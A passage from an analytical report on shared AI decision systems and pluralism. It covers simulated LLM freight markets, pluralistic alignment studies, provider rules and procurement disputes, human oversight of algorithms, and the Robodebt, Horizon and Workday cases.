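The agreement then weakened. On average the three most popular hauliers received 79 per cent of first choices on the first day, but their share settled at about 42 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent that random choice would have given them. The favourite ran out of trucks, so loads went to other hauliers, including newcomers with no customer ratings, and its price rose until many agents chose other hauliers. In further runs with slower price changes, the favourite's share fell more slowly but ended up in about the same place, so limited capacity caused most of the decline. The adjustment raised average prices for shippers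 from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale.

The researchers then tried to reduce the concentration deliberately:

| Market design | Top three hauliers' share of choices at the end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model only | 46% |
| Models from all three companies | 41% |
| OpenAI's model, with each haulier's remaining capacity shown | 29% |

The 46 per cent comes from a larger set of runs than the 42 per cent above. Mixing the three companies' models made no clear difference, though the study could have missed a modest one with only five runs. Showing how much room each haulier had left made a large difference and roughly doubled the shippers' gains. Replacing customer ratings with the hauliers' true reliability did not reduce concentration. That result is hard to generalise, because an unreliable haulier in this market delivered just as well as a reliable one.

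All 50 agents also used the same basic instructions, which probably exaggerates how much real companies' systems would agree, so Ezaki and colleagues call their first-day result an upper bound. The brand of model mattered in one respect. When every shipper used Anthropic's model, choices stayed spread out however many hauliers each agent could see, but with the other two companies' models, choices became much more concentrated once the lists grew beyond about ten hauliers.

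The market spread the loads among hauliers without making the agents' judgments more independent, since many still wanted the same haulier and had to settle for another. Trucks fill up and popular hauliers can raise their prices, but no similar limit stops a benefits office from refusing any number of claimants for the same mistaken reason, or more doctors from accepting the same wrong diagnosis.

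### The person judged is rarely the customer

In the credit market, borrowers pay the agencies that rate them, so the danger is that agencies are too lenient. In the benefits system, the office chooses and pays for the decision system, and claimants have to accept whatever it buys. Providers competing for the contract therefore have to satisfy the office. Competition may help an office that wants accurate decisions to get them, but if ministers have told the office to cut spending, it may prefer a system that refuses more claims, and competition will help it get one.

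The convex hull condition does not protect the claimant, because it concerns the user's goals, and the user is the office. Extending the theorem to many users would help her only if she became one of them. She cannot take her claim to an office that uses another provider, so no company loses her business by treating her badly.

An office that wanted independent judgment could require it in the contract. Few suppliers would offer it without being asked, because a product whose results often differ from the market leader's is hard to sell to a buyer who wants fewer disputes.

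The claimant can also become a customer by using an AI adviser to prepare her appeal. The company that makes the adviser then has a reason to find errors in the office's decision, much as a defence lawyer has a reason to answer the prosecutor. For this to work, she needs to see the evidence the office relied on. Her adviser must also be able to detect what the office's system missed, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

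## Whether one shared system can apply many standards

A benefits office and a claimant's adviser could use the same language model and still reach different conclusions, provided the model can apply the standard each asks for. Pluralism might then survive inside a shared system, because the standards stay separate, whereas pooling combines many judgments into one answer.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, described three ways to build such a system.

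| Design | What the model does | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Presents all the reasonable answers | No reasonable answer is missing |
| Steering | Answers from a perspective that somebody has specified | The answer follows from that perspective |
| Matching | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | The model's frequencies equal the population's |

They call the first design "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

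Many questions don't require a system to apply more than one standard. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight kinds, from questions with one verifiable answer to requests for advice. They argue that varied answers help with only some of these kinds. Whoever sorts the questions therefore decides which ones are open to more than one good answer.

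### One newborn, three designs

A girl born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator two days after doctors resuscitated her. Scans show severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She might survive, but perhaps with severe disability, and nobody can yet tell how severe. Today her doctors must either insert a new line into a vein and continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Her parents want every treatment. Several clinicians think the procedures and sedation have become disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law allow either course. The case comes from Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*

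A model built to present the range would set out both courses, with the parents' wishes and the chance of survival on one side and the burden of treatment on the other. It would leave the decision to the people in the room. This design suits advice, but somebody still has to define the range. Too wide a range gives weak positions the same space as strong ones, and too narrow a range leaves out a reasonable view. Reasonable views can also be left out in law. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a single answer can push aside the rival readings the parties are arguing about.

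With steering, the hospital would state its standard first. One hospital might tell the model to follow the parents' wishes unless treatment is certain to fail, and the model would recommend continuing. Another might tell it to avoid painful treatment when severe disability is likely, and the same model would recommend comfort care. Steering comes closest to what separate institutions do now. But the parents would get the standard of whichever hospital they were in, and the model's provider would decide which standards a hospital may request.

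To match a population, the model needs data on how people's views divide. If 60 per cent of doctors would continue treatment and 40 per cent would stop, the model would recommend continuing in 60 per cent of its answers. Across a thousand hospitals this would preserve the doctors' disagreement, but the advice given to any one family would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend matching for simulating populations and testing surveys, and they warn against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

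The choice of population also matters, since newborn specialists, disabled adults and the general public might divide differently. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* how a good overall match can hide errors. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group would continue treatment. A model that reversed the two figures would still match the combined figure of 50 per cent, but it would misrepresent both groups.

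### Do models hold to a requested standard?

Chandak and colleagues gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 American doctors and 12 language models, and asked each model about each case ten times. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors most. When the researchers stopped telling the models to choose, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one option.

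This consistency is a failure only if the aim was to match the doctors, since a hospital would not want advice that changed when a doctor asked the same question twice. The models did better at presenting the range of values. On average, their explanations mentioned 86 per cent of the values at stake, weighting the two sides equally. The models differed from one another roughly as much as the doctors did, but a patient usually deals with only one model.

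A stricter test gave worse results. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 contested questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped participants by the statements they agreed with, and counted a group as covered if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the groups. All eight models together covered only 69 per cent, counting any group that at least one of them represented.

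The two studies measured different things. A model can mention a patient's autonomy without making someone who cares deeply about autonomy feel represented. The eight models are also now old, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present several perspectives.

Steering matters most to institutions, because they have standards of their own. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested steering on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. They estimated from the court's past decisions how much weight it gave to each of 45 features of a case, such as delay or access to a lawyer. They did the same for ten models and compared each model's weights with the court's. A similarity of 1 means the same relative weights, 0 means no relation, and a negative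 number means the weights tend to point in opposite directions.

Without guidance, the models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Weller and Barkett then told the models which features the court treated as important. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. Models that already resembled the court changed little. So an institution can sometimes move a model a long way towards its own standard with written instructions.

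The same method largely failed on historical German consumer credit decisions, where none of the five models tested scored above 0.21. When given the bank's weights, the models put more weight on ordinary factors such as the state of an applicant's current account. But four of the five put less weight than before on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a factor the bank had used.

Perhaps the developers' training against discrimination overrode the bank's standard. Many people would welcome that, but the provider's values would then have replaced the customer's. Or the models may have been bad at the task, since they got only 44 to 54 per cent of cases right on a sample where guessing would get half. Weller and Barkett could not separate these explanations. *POW* (2025), an audit of models' political range, found a similar limit. Most of the models it covered would not or could not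 argue for authoritarian positions, or for some economically right-wing ones.

A model that adopts a standard may also lose it as a conversation goes on. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had three models hold ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. In some conversations, they pushed both sides towards security and away from self-direction, the value that all three models favoured by default. They estimated each model's leaning from its internal activity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far that leaning moved between the first turn and the last. Positive numbers mean movement towards self-direction.

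| Model | No push | Assistant steered by written instructions | Assistant steered by altering its internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.87 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.25 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.89 | −0.14 |

With written instructions, both Llama models moved back towards their default more than they did with no push, while Qwen barely moved. Altering the models' internal activity held them in place better than instructions did, but in one direction it made the conversation less coherent. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's default usually won.

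These were small open models, well behind the best available in late 2026. A shift in internal activity also does not necessarily change the advice a user reads. Still, a hospital that tested only a model's first answer could miss the problem.

A system can lose a standard in ways other than drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which models played people with assigned values. By a strict measure, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of those played by a small Google model changed their values after their first two conversations. Yet the population ended up with a different spread of values from the one assigned, with more weight on survival. Testing only for change during the conversations would have missed most of this difference.

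### Gates to opportunity

Even if a model followed every standard perfectly, people could still depend on that single model's decisions to get a job or a home. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on the people subject to such decisions. It defines algorithmic pluralism as a state in which the algorithms in use, alone or together, do not severely restrict people's opportunities.

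"Algorithmic Pluralism" builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must pass through to reach many of the things they value. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether it is a strict requirement or only a preference. Its legitimacy depends on its justification. For an algorithm, the justification includes both how accurate it is and why its measure should be used at all.

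Fishkin discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary society, in which warriors get all the good things and a test at sixteen decides who becomes one. Giving every child the same training would make the contest fairer, but a gifted craftsman would still end up with nothing, so the society needs more than one route to a good life. For the same reason, Jain and colleagues think a severe bottleneck deserves attention even when it is legitimate. The employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces creates an illegitimate but mild bottleneck, whereas an accurate test that every employer used would create a severe one.

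They list five things that could be plural: the components of algorithms, the criteria, the decision processes, the deciders and the opportunities people actually get. In their view, only the last is essential, and the others matter as ways of achieving it. They imagine a rich society with one algorithm that gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year. This society has one decider and one criterion but plenty of opportunity. By contrast, ten companies using ten different algorithms give a person no more opportunity if they all reject her.

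This is a good test for hiring and leads to practical proposals. Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect data on rejections from across an industry, because no single employer can see whom its competitors turn away. They also support Creel and Hellman's idea of adding some randomness to decisions where the evidence about applicants is uncertain.

This test works less well for courts and other bodies that check decisions. In the one-algorithm society, nearly everyone prospers, but no independent body can declare the algorithm wrong, and someone it excludes by mistake can only wait for next year. Fishkin's principles call for several sources of authority, and the case of the injured warehouse worker shows why that matters in its own right. She needs a tribunal that can find and correct an error in her nine points, which a second chance at the same test would not give her.

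### Who sets the limits?

Providers decide which standards their models may apply, and the leading ones publish their rules. OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

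Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Businesses that build products on Claude can change its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and their users can change it further within the limits those businesses set. A benefits office with a Claude chatbot would therefore have more control over it than claimants would, although Anthropic does not let businesses use Claude against their users' basic interests.

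Anthropic wants Claude to handle contested questions rather like a judge or civil servant who serves people of every political view. By default, it should give balanced information, use neutral words and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, without pretending the evidence is balanced when it is not. The Model Spec's 2025 editions included similar instructions to describe the significant views fairly and not to pursue an agenda. The October revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance and left more to the model's judgment.

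Both companies thus default to presenting the range of views but allow some steering. But covering that range can conflict with seeming neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that those representing more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but a bland, centrist answer could well seem neutral while leaving out most views.

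Anthropic goes into more detail about concentrated power, telling Claude to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such seizures have historically needed "many hands", including soldiers and officials who could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those hands. In its 2025 text, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, and it now lists human agency as one of its five values.

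These commitments depend on the companies that made them. Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. Anthropic has good safety reasons for this, but it can therefore train a different view of legitimate power into a later model. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

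### Pressure through procurement

A government can influence every provider at once because they all want its business. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. Contracts must let agencies charge a supplier for removing its model if they cancel because the supplier broke these terms. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions that December.

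Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also tells officials to give suppliers latitude in how they comply, and companies can still sell other models to private customers. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer may give everyone the version that satisfies federal buyers. Officials would then influence the default answers that hospitals and newspapers get, without regulating either.

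The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about what customers may do with a model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that the law already governed its conduct and that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions. On 27 February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which allowed use for all lawful purposes but, OpenAI said, protected similar limits.

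Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation before her. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, also in an interim ruling, declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute. It gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses.

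Any customer may refuse terms it dislikes, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. The attempt to penalise the supplier beyond the lost contract made this case unusual. The case also showed that having several providers can strengthen the buyer, because the department had another provider ready when Anthropic refused.

### Permission and law

The central objection to pluralism inside a shared system is that an institution can apply its own standard only while others permit it. A hospital may have told its model to put the parents' wishes first, but the provider could forbid that instruction, or a government could press the provider to forbid it. The hospital's standard is a setting in someone else's software, so the hospital lacks the "will of its own" that Madison wanted each branch of government to have.

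A provider can also change the standard without meaning to. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, its usual recommendation differed from that of GPT-5.2 in 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital that switched between the two models would have changed its advice on about one dilemma in eight, even if its staff's views on medical ethics had stayed the same.

Defenders can reply that institutions have always worked within limits set by others. When Parliament rewrites the benefits test, the tribunal must apply the new one. Doctors practise under a register created by statute. The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished the constitutional rules that allocate authority from the operational rules that govern everyday work. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies her distinction to groups of AI agents. People would set the purposes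 and limits, and agents would choose how to work within them. But Törnberg says those who set the limits must answer to the people affected.

The reply is right that independence never meant freedom from all limits, but legal limits usually change differently from a model. Parliament debates a bill in public and publishes the result, and the tribunal's members decide what it means for the case before them. They can accept the new test and still find that the benefits office misapplied it. A provider, however, can change a model overnight without explaining how its judgments will differ. If the tribunal's standard existed only as an instruction to the same model the office used, one update could change both the office's decision and the outcome of the appeal.

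A shared system is therefore less dangerous to an institution that keeps people who know its standard and can apply it without the model, since they could notice when the answers changed. The institution's contract could also require the provider to give notice of updates. Or the institution could run its own copy of a model, though that copy would still reflect the developer's training choices. Anthropic could take the government to court because the law limits what officials may do to a company, but a hospital that objects to its provider's new rules may have only its contract to rely on.

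## Whether courts, regulators and human reviewers can correct a shared system

Unlike a hospital that objects to its provider's new rules, the people whose cases the system decides usually have no contract with the provider. They depend on institutional checks, which are powers outside the system to review, reverse or stop what it does. If the benefits office wrongly gives the injured warehouse worker nine points, she would meet these checks in roughly this order.

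| Check | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | The office tells her that it used software and what the software relied on |
| Human review | An official has the time, evidence and authority to reach a different answer |
| Appeal | Independent members hear her case, and the office applies their ruling to similar cases |
| Court | She can pay for lawyers and get records that the office or its provider holds |
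| Regulator or public inquiry | Investigators can demand documents, and the government acts on what they find |

### Finding out what happened

Most large American employers use AI in hiring, but few rejected applicants have sued over it. Experts think this is partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used the software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Asylum seekers in Britain have the same problem, since the Home Office does not tell them that it uses a language model to summarise their interviews.

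European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It said the credit company had to explain, in terms she could follow, how it had used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator could examine the material and decide how much she should see.

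Such explanations suit a credit score based on a few factors. A language model can write a plausible reason for any decision, but that reason may not describe how the model reached it. The warehouse worker might learn more from a list of the documents the system had read. If the list included someone else's hospital scan, she could point that out without knowing anything about the model.

### Putting a person in charge

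Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, as the experiments on automation bias also found. Green argued that the requirement can therefore do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting the agency blame the official who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

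Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the agency's staff can supervise it in practice. The public would have a chance to review that evidence.

Some officials do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scored reports to a child-abuse hotline, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. Staff could also draw on their conversations with callers and on the family's records.

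Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for human review as a legal remedy, because an agency has most reason to buy a system that outperforms its staff. A reviewer might still be valuable in unusual cases, which an average over all cases would not show.

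Bias is harder for reviewers to catch than a wrong score. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants making hiring and lending decisions followed advice from a discriminatory system as readily as advice from a fair one. A loan officer who sees one reasonable-looking refusal at a time is unlikely to notice that the system refuses too many women.

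The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that public bodies use for benefits and asylum, and many that companies use for hiring and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

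None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that EU safety laws already cover. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards to follow before the duties began.

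The Act also requires providers to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice. The requirement that supervisors have competence and authority is more useful, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require agencies to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Airports test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. A benefits office could similarly add files with known errors to its reviewers' work.

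### Robodebt: the tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a way to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed, it expected people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, its software often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

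Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $550 each time. She then finds a job, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, and stops claiming. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. The software calculates an overpayment for each fortnight in which she received benefits:

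($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425

13 × $425 = $5,525

The department bills a woman $5,525 that she does not owe. Averaging earnings works for people whose earnings are steady, but many welfare recipients move in and out of work.

In early 2015, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned that the plan might need new legislation, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that went to the Cabinet did not disclose that the department intended to average people's incomes.

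People could first ask the department for an internal review of a debt. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran these reviews in 2017, later agreed that averaging could give inaccurate figures. But the prevailing view in the department was that it could rely on tax data when it couldn't reach an employer, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported, so a reviewer who held this view would repeat the software's mistake.

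The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department, did better. In 431 cases, the earliest from 2016, it was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114, it accepted averaging given the circumstances of the case. One member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in March 2017 that the debts had no legal foundation.

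The department did not appeal against Carney's ruling, although an appeal might have led to a binding decision on the law. It accepted the result for the person concerned and kept averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out about them. A tribunal that corrects one case at a time cannot keep up with software that repeats the same error. The scheme eventually raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, roughly a thousand for each of the 431 decisions.

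The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, also investigated in 2017. The office asked for clearer letters and better support but did not resolve the question of legality. Officials had withheld relevant legal advice, and the later public inquiry criticised both the department and the Ombudsman's office.

Litigation succeeded where these checks had failed, though the government tried to avoid a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had seized. Her debt of more than $2,500 fell to $1.48 when officials used her actual earnings. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income and conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared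 Amato's debt unlawful.

The department had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A class action ended in a settlement that the government valued at $1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only $112 million was compensation. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, began in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Her inquiry could explain why the scheme had lasted so long, but the lawsuits had stopped it more than three years before she reported.

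### Horizon: courts that trusted the computer

In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts wrongly convicted subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that recorded transactions in post office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. The Post Office often brought its own prosecutions, so the organisation that relied on Horizon also investigated and prosecuted the people accused.

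Until 2000, English prosecutors who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule, and the Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted it repealed. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not.

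Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She blamed Horizon, but to rebut the presumption she needed records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was prosecuting her. Her lawyers' requests for more information largely failed. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025). That increase should have raised suspicions, but each court looked only at the branch in the case it was hearing.

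*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, 555 subpostmasters won a group lawsuit in which experts finally examined the error records of the Post Office's Horizon system. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that earlier versions of the system had not been remotely robust. The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each.

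The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Hundreds of others remained until a television drama in January 2024 made the scandal a national issue. Parliament then quashed convictions in bulk through an Act that took effect that May. This was quick and humane, but politicians were overturning court verdicts without examining each case, which would be dangerous for any legislature to make a habit of. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

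The presumption that computer evidence is reliable has outlasted the Post Office scandal. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on possible reforms. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence was reliable when a party challenged it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter tests and that their criminal courts still function.

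The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. It worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft aimed to improve compliance with existing law on hearsay and machine evidence, a much smaller change than Chakrabarti's. The rules the committee made in June did not change the section on hearsay.

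The committee's concern is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes phone records or other computer data. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in policing, proposed different levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. A simple test could then be enough for a breathalyser with a calibration certificate, while a prosecutor relying on a language model would have more to prove.

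### Reaching the company behind the decision

Horizon's victims could at least sue the Post Office, which had accused them. When one company supplies a score and another acts on it, each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

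The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could avoid explaining it by saying that it had decided nothing. These decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and the person normally has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

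The phrase "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A lender that wanted to avoid the ruling could have an employee approve every refusal. Courts would then have to ask how often employees disagreed with the score. The Polish job centres, where staff changed fewer than one result in a hundred, would find it hard to deny that they drew strongly on their scores.

American courts are considering a similar question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruitment software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, though it was not the employer for any of those jobs.

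In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated the work of rejecting applicants to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that she wanted to avoid a loophole in the law. This was also the concern in the SCHUFA case.

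In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can challenge a practice that disadvantages older people even if nobody intended it to, HR Dive (2026) reported. Three months later she held that California's discrimination law could apply to people applying for jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed the claim that the software used gaps in employment as a sign of disability to proceed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

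More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make all the decisions and that each chooses which features to use. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

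Workday's last point is serious, because the AI can't have caused a rejection by an employer that never used it. But it also shows how little applicants can find out for themselves. The plaintiffs wanted people joining the claim to pick out the employers they had applied to from a list of all employers that had used Workday's services. Workday objected, and Lin let it give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled the AI features, HR Dive reported. The administrator would check whether people were eligible.

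Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. If she makes each applicant sue separately, they could still challenge individual rejections, but few could afford to show that one system had treated them similarly at many companies. That pattern distinguishes systemic exclusion from bad luck, and a group case is one of the few ways to prove it.

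### What auditors look for

Regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim to find a lawyer, but their priorities change with governments. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, which left more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

Auditors could help correct a shared system if they examine the decisions it makes. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors will examine each company's safety controls. They might check, for example, whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and acts on the results.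 A developer could pass such an audit even if a benefits office were using its model to refuse one valid claim in ten, because the auditor would have no reason to look at claims.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit comparing how the tools treat applicants by sex and race. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. Some of the rest may not have used a tool that the law covers, and employers can largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the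 same companies.

Even a careful comparison of groups can miss errors that affect every group equally. Robodebt's arithmetic, for example, would have been wrong whatever a person's sex or race. To find such errors, someone has to redo individual decisions from the original evidence.

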